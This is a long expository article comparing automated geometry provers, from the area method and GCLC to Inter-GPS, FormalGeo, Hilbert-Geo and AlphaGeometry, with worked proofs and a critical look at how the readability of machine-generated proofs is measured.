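The areas of triangles formed by free points depend on one another, so reducing them to independent quantities can take extra work. For any four points, area(ABC) = area(ABD) + area(ADC) + area(DBC). The full method adds three reference points O, U and V, with OU and OV perpendicular and equally long, and describes each free point P by the areas of OUP and OVP. Since the area of OUP depends only on how far P is from the line OU, these two areas are Cartesian coordinates in another form. On a theorem that needs this last stage, the area method therefore ends up calculating with coordinates,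 as an algebraic prover does from the start.

### What the method can prove

The area method applies to what Janičić and colleagues call constructive geometry statements. In these statements, the five steps produce the figure, and the conclusion is an equation between polynomials in the three quantities. The method always terminates on such statements and correctly determines whether they are true. They include the theorems of Ceva, Menelaus, Pappus and Thales.

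The method's main limitation involves circles. A line usually meets a circle at two points, and in general none of the five steps can construct a specific one of them. But if one intersection is already in the figure, steps 3 and 4 can construct the other as its mirror image. The same approach works for two circles.

The basic method also can't prove inequalities, such as the one GeoGebra Discovery confirmed about the sides of a triangle and its inscribed circle. It can't express that one point lies between two others, because its axioms include no notion of order. Extensions of the method handle inequalities, solid geometry and hyperbolic geometry.

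Algebraic provers are faster than the area method, whose equations can grow quickly. In the worst case, each occurrence of a constructed point doubles the degree, so ten occurrences can produce a degree of 1,024. Janičić and colleagues add that the degree is usually far lower, especially if the program simplifies the equations as it goes.

### Ceva's theorem in three eliminations

Take a triangle ABC and a point P. The line AP meets BC at D, BP meets AC at E, and CP meets AB at F. Ceva's theorem states that

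- (AF/FB) · (BD/DC) · (CE/EA) = 1.

The points A, B, C and P are free. F is the last constructed point, so it goes first. Triangles APC and BCP share the side CP, so their areas have the same ratio as the distances of A and B from the line CP. Because AB crosses this line at F, those distances have the ratio AF to FB. The other two points work the same way:

- Remove F: AF/FB = area(APC)/area(BCP).
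- Remove E: CE/EA = area(CPB)/area(ABP).
- Remove D: BD/DC = area(BPA)/area(CAP).

The product of the three ratios is now

- area(APC) · area(CPB) · area(BPA) / (area(BCP) · area(ABP) · area(CAP)).

Each triangle in the numerators also appears in the denominators, with its corners listed in the same direction from a different starting point, so the areas cancel and the product is 1. For example, if triangles PAB, PBC and PCA have areas 3, 4 and 2, the ratios are 2/4, 4/3 and 3/2.

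The theorem needs some non-degeneracy conditions. AP must not be parallel to BC, or D would not exist, and the same goes for the other two lines. F must also differ from B, D from C and E from A, so that no ratio has a zero denominator.

This proof needs no auxiliary construction, and a reader can shade the triangles on the figure at each step. It also shows why the theorem is true, since the three ratios compare the areas of the same three triangles.

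### The same proof in 32 steps

GCLC, a program for drawing geometric figures, has the area method built in and uses it to prove Ceva's theorem in about a thousandth of a second. Quaresma and Graziani reproduce the printed proof at the highest level of detail. The proof fills more than two pages and has 32 steps: 3 eliminations, 6 geometric steps and 23 algebraic steps.

The eliminations are steps 4, 12 and 24, and the steps between them are mostly bookkeeping. GCLC's lemma applies to AF/BF, so step 1 rewrites FB as BF and adds a factor of −1, and the next two steps only move brackets. At least six steps only remove a multiplication by 1. After the last elimination, the program still needs eight steps to cancel the areas. It rewrites two of the areas with minus signs and then carries the signs through nested fractions.

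GCLC can print a proof at eight levels of detail, and by default it prints a shorter version than this, meant for human readers. The most detailed level contains enough for a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify every step after a conversion. At every level the printout is a trace of the steps the program used.

Janičić and colleagues also print an extract from GCLC's proof of the midpoint theorem, which states that if M is the midpoint of AC and N the midpoint of BC, then MN is parallel to AB. Proving the theorem by hand takes two eliminations. MN is parallel to AB if area(MAB) = area(NAB), and the midpoint lemma reduces both sides to ½ area(CAB).

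GCLC took 45 steps, including five eliminations, and near the end it printed the line 0 = 0 + ½ · (0 + (−1 · 0)). The user had named the lines in the other order, "AB is parallel to MN", which the program translated as area(AMN) = area(BMN). Each side then contains both constructed points, M and N, so the program has more to eliminate.

A shorter printout can also hide a change to the theorem. Some elimination lemmas have two versions, one for when a point lies on a certain line and one for when it doesn't. If GCLC can't prove which is true, it assumes that the point is off the line and adds this to the non-degeneracy conditions. This avoids splitting the proof into two cases, but the proof may cover fewer figures than the user asked about.

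Narboux's version, written for the proof assistant Coq, proves the two cases separately. This leaves the user's theorem unchanged but adds branches to the proof. Coq checks each step, and the method relies on more than 700 lemmas that Narboux also proved in Coq. Coq has since been renamed Rocq, and the current package, *coq-area-method*, includes over 100 examples, including Ceva's theorem. Janičić and colleagues state that the formal proofs the program produces are not readable, so it also prints a short text that lists the eliminations as they happen.

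### Three ways to score a proof

The inventors of the area method proposed a test for whether one of its proofs is readable. It uses two numbers: *maxt*, the number of terms in the largest polynomial in the proof, and *lems*, the number of elimination lemmas. A proof passes if

- maxt ≤ 5, or
- lems ≤ 10, or
- maxt ≤ 10 and lems ≤ 20.

According to Quaresma and Graziani, the inventors' program had proved 478 theorems. Of these proofs, 66.9% meet the first condition and 42.6% the second. For the third, the only figure is that 73.2% use at most 20 lemmas, and some of those may have polynomials with more than 10 terms. Since one condition is enough, at least two thirds of the proofs pass, though the people who built the prover also set the limits. Ceva's theorem passes easily, with maxt = 1 and lems = 3, neither of which counts its 23 algebraic steps.

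The de Bruijn factor is a ratio of file sizes:

- de Bruijn factor = size of the formal proof / size of an ordinary written proof.

The de Bruijn factor comes from N. G. de Bruijn's Automath project, which translated mathematics into a form that a computer could check. It originally measured how much longer the translation was than the source text. Freek Wiedijk later proposed compressing both files before comparing them, so that formatting would matter less. Quaresma and Graziani apply the factor to automatic provers and treat anything below 2 as readable, but they note that this limit needs further study.

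They give Ceva's theorem a factor of 1.09 in one table and 1.6 in another, without explaining the difference. The 1.09 comes from comparing compressed files of 136 and 124 kilobytes. A short proof needs only a few kilobytes of text, so most of each file is probably fonts and layout, which would move the ratio towards 1 regardless of the proofs.

Quaresma and Graziani's own coefficient takes more of the proof into account:

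- coefficient = (cost − steps) × (hard steps + different lemmas).

A proof's score follows an idea of the French mathematician Émile Lemoine, who rated ruler-and-compass constructions by counting their operations. Each simplification adds 1. A lemma adds the full score of its own proof the first time it appears, and less after that, because the reader only has to match it to new points. A step counts as hard if its lemma adds at least 1,848.

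For Ceva's theorem, drawing the figure adds 22 to the total and the 23 algebraic steps add 23. The elimination lemma adds 84 the first time it is used and 14 each of the next two times, for a total of 112. The six geometric steps add 63, because each applies one of two other lemmas, which reverse a segment's direction or reorder a triangle's corners. The total is 220. With 32 steps, no hard steps and three different lemmas, the coefficient is (220 − 32) × (0 + 3) = 564.

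Quaresma and Graziani also work it out for two other theorems. One states that the perpendicular bisectors of a triangle's sides meet at its circumcentre, the centre of the circle through its corners. The other is about a line through the centroid, the point where the medians meet. The distances from this line to the two corners on one side of it add up to the distance to the third corner.

| | Ceva | Circumcentre | Centroid distances |
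|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 220 | 8,554 | 19,989 |
| Steps | 32 | 591 | 4,119 |
| Hard steps | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Different lemmas | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Coefficient | 564 | 127,408 | 269,790 |
| Readability class | high | medium | low |
| de Bruijn factor | 1.09 or 1.6 | 37.63 | 47.31 |

Quaresma and Graziani found the limits between the classes, 48,000 and 135,000, by using a clustering program to sort the coefficients of 71 proofs into three groups. "High readability" therefore means that a proof resembles the simpler ones in that collection, not that people can read it.

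The formula subtracts the number of steps from the cost, so a simplification, which adds 1 to each, leaves the coefficient unchanged. The printout for Ceva's theorem would still score (197 − 9) × 3 = 564 without the 23 algebraic steps that make it tedious. The coefficient measures how demanding the lemmas are, and a proof can add any number of trivial lines without raising it.

Ceva's theorem scores as easy on all three measures and the other two score as difficult, which Quaresma and Graziani take as a sign that their coefficient is consistent with the older measures. But the proofs have 32, 591 and 4,119 steps, so counting steps would have sorted them the same way. A harder test would compare a short proof that uses difficult lemmas with a long one made of trivial steps.

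### Long proofs of easy theorems

Both difficult cases are simple theorems. One is that the perpendicular bisectors of the sides of triangle ABC meet at a single point. Let O be the point where the bisectors of AB and BC meet. Every point on the first bisector is equally far from A and B, and every point on the second is equally far from B and C. So OA = OB = OC, and O also lies on the bisector of AC. A pupil can follow this proof in a minute, but GCLC needs 591 steps to prove the same theorem.

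A likely cause is the way GCLC represents a perpendicular bisector. It adds the midpoint of the side and a second point on the perpendicular, then draws the line through both. The program has to eliminate these extra points as well as O, and each elimination can replace one quantity with several. Helper points caused a similar problem in GeoGebra Discovery's proof of the altitude theorem. The short proof works because it goes directly from "on the bisector" to "equally far from both ends", without locating the bisector.

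The centroid theorem has a short proof in the area method's terms. Let G be the centroid and X another point on the line. Triangles XGA, XGB and XGC share the side XG, so their areas are proportional to the distances of A, B and C from the line. Since G is the average of the three corners, the average of the three signed areas is area(XGG), as in the midpoint lemma. Their sum is therefore 3 · area(XGG), which is zero. Corners on opposite sides of the line have areas with opposite signs, so the theorem follows.

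Each of the 4,119 steps in GCLC's version applies a lemma about areas and lengths or simplifies an expression. A mathematician could check any one of them, but nobody would read them all to learn why the theorem is true. The rules of the area method make each step readable, but the length of the proof depends on how the user or the program sets up the figure and on what the fixed order of elimination produces. The method has no step that checks whether a different formulation would be shorter.

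### Which readers?

Janičić and colleagues write that a mathematician can easily understand these proofs. But according to *Interactive, Intelligent Tutoring for Auxiliary Constructions in Geometry Proofs* (2017), the area method has had only limited success in education because its proofs use special axioms about area instead of the ones in textbooks. Pupils know how to find the area of a triangle, but they have probably never seen a negative area or a Pythagoras difference.

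The related full-angle method produces proofs closer to those taught in school. A full angle is the angle from one line to another, and two full angles count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 180°. Ordinary inscribed angles on the same chord of a circle are equal if their vertices lie on the same side of the chord, and otherwise add up to 180°. As full angles they are always equal, so one proof covers every version of the figure. Chou, Ye and Gao later worked on presenting such proofs step by step on a moving diagram in the program Java Geometry Expert.

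Quaresma and Santos (2015), in *Visual Geometry Proofs in a Learning Context*, drew a similar series of pictures for the area proof of Ceva's theorem but knew of no program that could produce one. *Automating the Generation of High School Geometry Proofs using Prolog* (2020) rejects both the area method and the full-angle method for a high school tutoring program, because the program's proofs had to be readable to pupils and use only what they had learned.

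None of the three measures accounts for the reader's knowledge. *Towards a Geometry Automated Provers Competition* (2020) mentions a more direct test, in which a proof counts as readable if people can't tell it from one a person wrote. Quaresma and Graziani planned to test their coefficient on mathematicians, computer scientists, education researchers and students. No results from that experiment, or from any other test of the three measures on readers, seem to have appeared.

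The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of study, *Ender* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which gave twelve school students in the United States eight short proofs, five of them with mistakes. Half the students saw an ordinary two-column proof beside a diagram marked only with the given facts. The other half used Ender, a display that marks each new fact on the diagram, draws arrows from the earlier steps that fact relies on, and shows missing conditions in red. The students using Ender answered 80% of the questions correctly, and the others 58%.

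Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the red marks point to the mistakes and the clearest improvement was on questions about finding and correcting them. The sample is also small, and each student took part in only one session. Still, students with the plain version made 42 errors in recalling what the proof had already established, compared with 13 for those with Ender. Both groups read proofs with the same steps and reasons, so a measure that counts only steps and lemmas would have scored the two versions identically.

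## Inter-GPS and FormalGeo: textbook problems solved as lists of theorems

The area method's proofs use axioms that schools don't teach. Inter-GPS and FormalGeo instead use textbook theorems, such as the angle sum of a triangle or the law of sines, and return the answer with a list of the theorems they applied. Researchers disagree about whether a person can read such a list as a solution.

### How Inter-GPS gets from a picture to a number

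Lu and colleagues built Inter-GPS for Geometry3K, a set of 3,002 multiple-choice problems they collected from two school textbooks. The text of one problem only asks for y, to the nearest tenth. Everything else is in the picture, which shows a triangle ABC with AB = BC = 32, an angle of 54° at C, and a segment of length y from B that meets AC at a right angle at D.

The program first translates the text by matching it against fixed patterns, which here gives only `Find(y)`. For the picture, it finds the lines and circles with standard image processing, and a neural network locates the labels and symbols. It then attaches each symbol to the nearest part of the figure that it could describe, so a right-angle mark can only go to two lines that really are perpendicular. A correct translation of this picture includes:

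```
Equals(LengthOf(Line(A,B)),LengthOf(Line(B,C)))
Equals(LengthOf(Line(A,B)),32)
Perpendicular(Line(B,D),Line(C,D))
Equals(MeasureOf(Angle(A,C,B)),54)
Equals(LengthOf(Line(B,D)),y)
```

Next, the solver adds whatever follows from definitions. For a triangle ABC, for example, it adds three points and three sides. It then applies theorems and tries to solve the resulting equations for the goal. In this problem BC = 32, and the law of sines in triangle BDC gives y/sin 54° = 32/sin 90°, so y ≈ 25.9, which is option C.

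A small neural network, the theorem predictor, predicts the order of the theorems. The textbooks came without solutions in the solver's language, so Lu and colleagues made their own training data. They ran the solver on up to 100 random theorem sequences for each problem and kept the shortest one that worked, which gave them 1,501 examples. If the predicted theorems don't produce an answer, the solver tries the theorems that need only addition and subtraction, and then the harder ones. It stops when the goal has a value or after 100 steps.

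In the published algorithm, the solver applies the whole predicted sequence of theorems before it first tries to calculate the goal. It adds every theorem to the list it returns and never removes the ones that contributed nothing. The list therefore accurately records what the program did, but a reader can't tell from it which theorems produced the answer.

### What FormalGeo added

FormalGeo has 196 theorems, compared with 17 in Inter-GPS, and can prove relations as well as calculate numbers. Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, FormalGeo7k, of 6,981 problems, each with a solution written as a sequence of theorems. *FGeo-TP* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 16 master's students spent around 13 weeks on the dataset.

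Given one of these sequences, FormalGeo's solver can replay the theorems and record which facts each one used and which new facts it produced. This record has the same columns as the six-step trace of the 40° triangle. The solver can complete every problem in the dataset this way.

Without a sequence of theorems to follow, the solver has to search. Forward search starts from the given facts and applies any theorem that fits until it reaches the goal. Backward search starts from the goal and looks for facts that would be enough to reach it. To find y in the triangle above, backward search could use the law of sines, which reduces the goal to finding the length BC and the angles at C and D, all of which are given in the picture.

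He and colleagues then trained BART, a language model, on the annotated solutions to predict the theorems for a new problem. Their system merges the model's five most likely theorem sequences, applies those theorems first and searches only if the problem is still unsolved. Each problem had a limit of 600 seconds.

| Search method | Solved without predictor | Timed out | Solved with predictor | Timed out |
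|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, random order | 39.71% | 51.22% | 68.76% | 29.23% |
| Backward, random order | 34.05% | 63.30% | 80.86% | 17.36% |

He and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 39.7% to 80.86%, which compares the best forward search with the best backward search. Backward search gained more from the predictor. They explain that the extra facts settle many of its smaller goals at once, whereas in forward search they also leave the solver with more theorems to try.

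It isn't clear how many of the solved problems were new to the predictor. He and colleagues set aside 15% of the dataset for testing, but the problem counts for each difficulty level in their results add up to all 6,981 problems, including those used for training. The scores are also from 2024, and newer systems have since been tried on FormalGeo data, such as Omni-Geo, in which a language model proposes steps and a solver executes them.

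Zhang and colleagues report that backward depth-first search, which follows one line of attack as far as it goes before trying another, has a failure rate of 2.42%, but this figure leaves out problems on which the search ran out of time. In results from He and colleagues, the same search solved 33.73% of the problems and ran out of time on 63.84%.

### Misread diagrams and endless searches

Inter-GPS's 57.5% dates from 2021, when the best purely neural system in the comparison managed 33.0% on the same Geometry3K questions. Lu and colleagues also tested Inter-GPS with a correct description of only the text or only the diagram, which shows where it lost marks:

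| | Diagram read by the program | Correct diagram description |
|---|---|---|
| Text read by the program | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Correct text description | 58.0% | 78.3% |

Almost all of the loss from parsing came from the diagram. A correct text description alone added half a point to the score, while a correct diagram description added 17.5 points. With both descriptions correct, the remaining errors came from the solver, which had no good way to handle shaded regions and combined shapes. The complete system scored 30.2% on area questions, hardly better than guessing.

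These scores include the program's random guesses. If every value it found led to the right option, it solved about 43% of problems when it scored 57.5%, and about 71% when it scored 78.3%.

People had written all the formal descriptions in He and colleagues' experiment, so FormalGeo's failures did not come from misreading diagrams. Most of the failures were timeouts, and the predictor caused some of them. An unnecessary theorem adds unnecessary facts, which match further theorems and add equations to solve. When He and colleagues let the system restart without the predictions after a timeout, the best forward score rose from 68.76% to 73.48%.

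In *Hilbert-Geo* (2026), Xu, Cheng and colleagues extended FormalGeo to solid geometry, with 120 predicates (the basic terms of the formal language) and 220 theorems. A language model that accepts images translates each problem into the formal language, and a symbolic solver then solves it. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) as the translator, the system solved 77.3% of the 1,908 problems in SolidFGeo2k. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 54.2%, and a group of 50 high school students scored 81.8%.

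Replacing Hilbert-Geo's parsed descriptions with correct ones written by people raised its score by only 1.4 points, to 78.7%, compared with a gain of 20.8 points for Inter-GPS. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the size of the search in one part of the paper and to faulty descriptions or faulty problems in another. The small gain suggests that parsing was not the main cause. Time was certainly a factor. When Xu and colleagues removed the 300-second limit, the solver completed 87% of 103 problems that had tended to time out.

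They also scored the translations directly by their similarity to the experts' versions, but this measure replaces every point name with the same placeholder before comparing. A translation that gives the length 5 to CD instead of AB would therefore get full marks for that line, although a single misplaced label can change the answer.

### A trace and the same solution for a pupil

One of Xu and colleagues' examples shows two identical boxes joined by a cylinder. Each box measures 25 by 20 by 33, and the cylinder has radius 6 and height 11. The task is to find the surface area of the whole solid. Hilbert-Geo uses FormalGeo's format for its traces, and this one has five steps (without the original punctuation and index numbers):

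```
circle_area_formula     P
circle_area_formula     Q
cuboid_area_formula     ABCDEFGH
cuboid_area_formula     IJKLMNOS
cylinder_area_formula   P, Q
```

P and Q are the two ends of the cylinder, and the eight-letter names are the boxes. The answer is 7940 + 60π. A pupil could write the solution like this:

> Each box has three pairs of equal faces, so its surface area is 2 × (25 × 20 + 25 × 33 + 20 × 33) = 3,970. Two boxes have 7,940. The cylinder covers a circle of radius 6 on each box, so we subtract 2 × 36π = 72π. The curved side of the cylinder adds 2π × 6 × 11 = 132π. The total is 7,940 − 72π + 132π = 7,940 + 60π, or about 8,128.

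The formulas are the easy part of this problem. The hard part is realising that the cylinder hides a circle on each box and that its own two ends don't count. That idea appears nowhere in the five steps, because it was already in the goal that the solver received:

- (box 1 − circle Q) + curved side of the cylinder + (box 2 − circle P)

The person or program that writes the formal description has to work this out first. Hilbert-Geo normally uses the language model for this step, and Xu and colleagues found that goals were the hardest part of a problem to translate. If the model failed to subtract the circles, the solver would return 7940 + 132π, even though every line of the trace would still be correct.

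The trace doesn't show what the diagram contributed either. The text gives the measurements but not how the three solids fit together. That information comes from the picture and enters the formal description through lines such as `Coplanar(U,ABCDQ)`, which puts Q, the centre of one end of the cylinder, in the same plane as a face of the first box. The input file lists facts from the text and facts from the image separately, so a patient reader could work out where each fact came from, but the list of theorems doesn't refer to either set.

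All five steps contribute to the answer, though two repeat earlier ones. A student would calculate one circle and one box and double the results, while the solver applies each formula separately to each named object.

Readers can also easily guess why the solver needed each formula, since the goal names all five areas. The reasons are harder to guess in longer problems. In a random forward search, the program tries a theorem because it fits the known facts and comes next in the search order. With a predictor, the program tries a theorem because solutions to similar problems in the training data used it. In both cases, the program could not have printed a geometric reason for its choice, because it had none.

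Hilbert-Geo averaged 159.1 reasoning steps per problem in the configuration that scored 77.3%. This figure appears to measure the length of the search, and a long search can still produce a solution of only five theorems. The translator that led to the fewest correct answers in the comparison averaged only 32 steps. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher averages to fuller descriptions, which allow larger searches.

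### Working back from the goal

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *E-GPS*, call Inter-GPS's solutions "redundant and vague". In their example, the list includes a theorem about equal radii that doesn't help solve the problem. It also omits the lines or angles to which each theorem applies, so a reader who sees "law of sines" has to work out which triangle it applies to.

Their solver, E-GPS, avoids both faults by reasoning backwards. It starts with the quantity the problem asks for, chooses a theorem that could give it, and treats each value the theorem needs as a new target. It repeats this until every target is known or solvable from the equations. If one route fails, it can try another. It calculates only after it has found a complete route, starting from the known values.

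At each stage, E-GPS records the target, the theorem and the values the theorem needs. For the triangle with the 54° angle, a record might read "to find BD, use the law of sines, which needs BC and the angles at C and D". This explains why the theorem is used, and the program chose the theorem for that same reason.

With the same 17 theorems and correct descriptions, E-GPS solved 79.8% of the Geometry3K problems, compared with 78.3% for Inter-GPS. E-GPS used 3.35 theorems on average, while Inter-GPS took 7.10 steps. Much of the difference in length probably comes from leaving out idle theorems.

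A solution can be roundabout even if every step contributes to the answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, E-GPS combines Pythagoras' theorem with the law of sines to find a length that the law of cosines gives directly. The solver could search for the shortest solution, but they note that this would take longer.

### Are the lists readable?

Zhang and colleagues describe FormalGeo's proofs as "readable, traceable, and verifiable", and Xu and colleagues call Hilbert-Geo's reasoning "human-readable". By contrast, Dai, Cabral and colleagues (2026), in *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction*, describe the outputs of Inter-GPS and AlphaGeometry, a prover for olympiad problems, as "non-human-readable". In their own system, a language model writes the solution from a solver's deductions.

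Both descriptions are too strong for the trace of the two boxes. Anyone who knows the formulas can understand `circle_area_formula P` with the labelled figure beside it and check the whole calculation in a few minutes. "Non-human-readable" fits Inter-GPS better, because its list of theorems doesn't name the lines and angles, so the reader has to reconstruct the solution.

But a pupil who got stuck on the problem would learn little from the five lines. They show that the areas of two circles matter but don't explain that the solver has to subtract them, or why, so the solution as a whole isn't readable even though each line is. On Quaresma and Graziani's scale, the trace reaches level 3, a proof in the prover's own language, while the pupil's version is at level 4.

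The two sides disagree partly because they compare symbolic solvers with different alternatives. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a competing neural solver. In *Learning to Solve Geometry Problems via Simulating Human Dual-Reasoning Process*, they credit symbolic solvers with "strong interpretability" but criticise how badly they generalise to large datasets. Neural solvers of the kind they discuss output a short program of arithmetic. For one problem about parallel lines, the program subtracts 40 from 180 and halves the result. This gives the correct answer, 70°, but the program doesn't mention parallel lines or any theorem. A list of named theorems explains much more than such a program does.

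Dai and colleagues also write that symbolic methods put interpretability first. This is consistent with their criticism if "interpretable" means that an expert can see which rules produced the answer, and "readable" means that an ordinary person can follow the solution. The trace of the boxes is interpretable in this sense for every step after the translation. The pupil's version is readable, but its sentence about the hidden circles describes reasoning that the solver never did. A program that turned the trace into the pupil's version would make it clearer but less faithful on this point.

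None of these papers reports a test with readers. Wu and colleagues rated the explainability of four systems themselves, in a table with ticks for reasoning, solving, theorems and the model itself. They gave E-GPS all four ticks and Inter-GPS two. Lu and colleagues paid crowd workers to solve the problems and provide a human score, and Xu and colleagues recruited 50 high school students for the same purpose. Neither paper mentions showing the participants a solver's solution.

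## AlphaGeometry: olympiad proofs as long machine traces

Inter-GPS and FormalGeo use only the points given in a problem. These are rarely enough for an olympiad problem, where the proof often depends on an auxiliary construction. Similarly, Gelernter's machine could not solve the trapezoid problem until its developers added the point K. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, finds such points by itself. A language model suggests them, and a symbolic solver (the engine) does all the proving.

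AlphaGeometry takes problems in its own formal language, and for the first version people had to translate them. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives the base-angle theorem as an example. The formal version describes a triangle with AB = AC and then states the goal, `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

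### Rules first, then a new point

*A Look into AlphaGeometry*, Crisostomo's mathematics thesis from Bologna, counts 43 if-then rules in the engine. The engine uses these rules to derive every fact it can, useful or not, and stops when it derives the goal or when nothing new follows.

If the engine has not proved the goal, the language model receives the problem and any earlier constructions and writes one sentence in the formal language describing a new construction. The engine adds it to the figure and starts again. The program tries several of the model's suggestions in parallel and stops when it finds a proof or reaches a fixed limit.

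Problem 1 of the 2004 olympiad shows why adding a point to the diagram can help. In triangle ABC, with AB and AC unequal, O is the midpoint of BC. The circle with diameter BC meets AB at M and AC at N. The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The circles BMR and CNR meet at R and at a second point P, and the task is to prove that P lies on BC.

The proof needs the fact that A, M, N and R lie on one circle, which is hard to derive from the given points. Suppose the language model proposes S, the point where the bisector of angle A meets the circle AMN again. The chords SM and SN are equal because the angles at A are equal, so S lies on the perpendicular bisector of MN. R lies there too, since OM = ON. Both points also lie on the bisector of angle A. Two different lines meet only once, so R and S are the same point, and R is on the circle.

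The first AlphaGeometry engine could not handle an argument of this kind because it had no way to treat two names as the same point. AlphaGeometry used other constructions for this problem. AlphaGeometry2, a later version that was part of Google DeepMind's system at the 2024 olympiad, can handle such an argument.

### An angle chase as linear equations

The rest of the 2004 proof only compares angles. To compare them, the engine gives every line a variable for its direction, the angle it makes with the horizontal. Directions that differ by 180° count as equal. The angle from one line to another (the "full angle" of the full-angle method) is then the difference between their variables.

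Write p, q and r for the directions of PB, PC and PR, m and n for those of MR and NR, and b and c for those of AB and AC. Each circle gives one equation:

- B, M, P and R lie on a circle: r − p = m − b.
- A, M, N and R lie on a circle: m − b = n − c.
- C, N, P and R lie on a circle: n − c = r − q.

If we move everything to the left and add the three equations, all the other terms cancel and leave q − p = 0. So PB and PC have the same direction, and since both lines pass through P, the points P, B and C lie on one line.

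The engine does this for all its equations at once. It writes the coefficients into a matrix, with a row for each equation and a column for each variable, and runs Gaussian elimination, the systematic form of the school method for simultaneous equations. It handles ratios by taking logarithms, which turns AB/CD = EF/GH into log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine then applies the rules to the resulting equalities, adds whatever they derive to the matrix, and repeats until neither part adds anything new.

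### Trace-back

By the time the engine derives the goal, it has also derived many unrelated facts. Inter-GPS left such steps in its list of theorems. AlphaGeometry removes them by trace-back, which starts at the goal and collects the facts that the last step used, then the facts behind those, and so on back to the premises.

For a fact derived by a rule, the program looks up the conditions that triggered the rule. For a chain of equalities, it finds the shortest route from one end to the other. For a result of the linear algebra, it looks for whole-number multiples of the original equations that add up to the new one, and chooses the combination that uses the fewest. In the 2004 problem, the three multipliers are all 1. GeoGebra Discovery's certificates have the same form, with polynomials in place of whole numbers.

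The remaining facts may still involve a point the proof doesn't need. Crisostomo describes a further round in which the program drops sets of auxiliary points, reruns the engine and keeps the proof with the fewest points.

On the 2004 problem, trace-back showed that the proof does not need O to be the midpoint of BC. The argument above uses only the fact that OM = ON, which puts R on the perpendicular bisector of MN. It therefore works for any circle that crosses AB and AC, as long as M and N are not equally far from A. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* described this more general solution for a lay audience.

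A person could have noticed this, but a written solution seldom records which premises went unused, and a trace does so automatically. The gain is slightly smaller than it looks, because the general theorem guarantees only that P, B and C are collinear, while the olympiad asked for a point between B and C. None of the nine basic relations in AlphaGeometry's first language describes the order of points on a line, so its goal left that requirement out.

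Trace-back also produced the training data, which included no human proofs. AlphaGeometry drew a billion random diagrams, derived every fact it could about each, and worked backwards from those facts to their proofs (Trinh and Luong, 2024). When a proof needed a point that the theorem's statement did not mention, that point became an example of an auxiliary construction. Removing near-duplicates left 100 million theorems, nine million of them with auxiliary constructions.

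The language model therefore learned which constructions tend to accompany which problems. Crisostomo calls this pattern matching rather than geometric reasoning. Although the training examples contain whole proofs, AlphaGeometry uses only the model's constructions when it solves a problem. Chervonyi and colleagues tried letting AlphaGeometry2's models write whole proofs. Most of the steps were correct, but the models couldn't complete a proof.

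### From 25 problems to all 30

Trinh and Luong tested AlphaGeometry on IMO-AG-30, a set of 30 problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2022. It solved 25 within the competition's time limit, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The symbolic engine alone solved 14. The set contains only problems that AlphaGeometry's first formal language could express, about two thirds of the geometry problems from the period. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated research, counts 12 goals in the set about equal lengths, 7 about points on a line and 5 about points on a circle.

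AlphaGeometry2 has a richer formal language than the first AlphaGeometry, a symbolic engine more than 300 times faster, and language models built on Google's Gemini. Chervonyi and colleagues tested it on every olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, 45 problems that became 50 when translated into that language. It solved 42 of the 50, compared with 27 for the first AlphaGeometry and an average of 40.9 for gold medallists. Six of the eight failures involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which the language still can't express. The team also tested it on 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for the olympiad but juries never chose, and it solved 20.

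These scores depend heavily on repeated guessing, which works even though the engine can't distinguish good ideas from lucky ones. Of the 50 problems, 26 need auxiliary constructions. When Chervonyi and colleagues used only the model's most likely suggestion, the system solved 2 of those 26. With 32 varied suggestions it solved 9, and the rest needed a large search.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, went further by removing the neural network. Their program added random points and ran the engine, up to 4,096 times for each problem, and solved 25 of the 30. Their full system, HAGeo, gives priority to points that look special in a numerical drawing, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to fall on a circle. It solved 28.

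The comparison with AlphaGeometry isn't quite even because Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times faster. In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches with the same engine. Sampling points in the style of HAGeo solved 26 problems, and a model trained on text and diagrams raised this to 29. On a larger set of roughly 400 problems collected by Duan and colleagues, the scores were 270 and 278. So the language model helps, but by less than AlphaGeometry's increase from 14 to 25 suggests.

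AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry both solve all 30 problems of the original set, so it can no longer separate the best systems. The larger set still can, as HAGeo solved 2 of 22 problems at the hardest of that set's five levels. TongGeometry, described in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), also invents problems, one of which appeared in a Beijing qualifying competition for the Chinese team.

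By 2026 a general language model could also prove a new olympiad geometry problem directly in a formal language. Problem 2 of the 2026 olympiad places two points K and L inside a triangle, subject to three equalities between angles, and asks for a proof that the centre of the circle AKL is equally far from the midpoints of AB and AC. Shen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to translate the problem into Lean and GPT-5.6-Sol to prove it. The proof took 82 minutes and fills 569 lines. Their formal version lets K and L lie on the edges of the triangles that the original requires them to be inside, so the proof covers slightly more than the olympiad asked.

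### What the printed proof looks like

The engine prints AlphaGeometry's proof by putting each deduction into the same pattern: the facts it used, with their numbers, then an arrow, then the new fact with a number of its own. *LeanGeo* (2025) reproduces part of the proof for Problem 1 of the 2000 olympiad. Three successive steps, in a slightly tidier form, are:

| Step | Facts used | New fact |
|---|---|---|
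| 14 | CE = CA, CG = CA | C is the centre of the circle AEG |
| 15 | the fact from step 14, AC ⊥ AB | ∠BAE = ∠AGE |
| 16 | I, G and A are collinear, ∠BAE = ∠AGE, EG ∥ AB | ∠IAB = ∠BAE |

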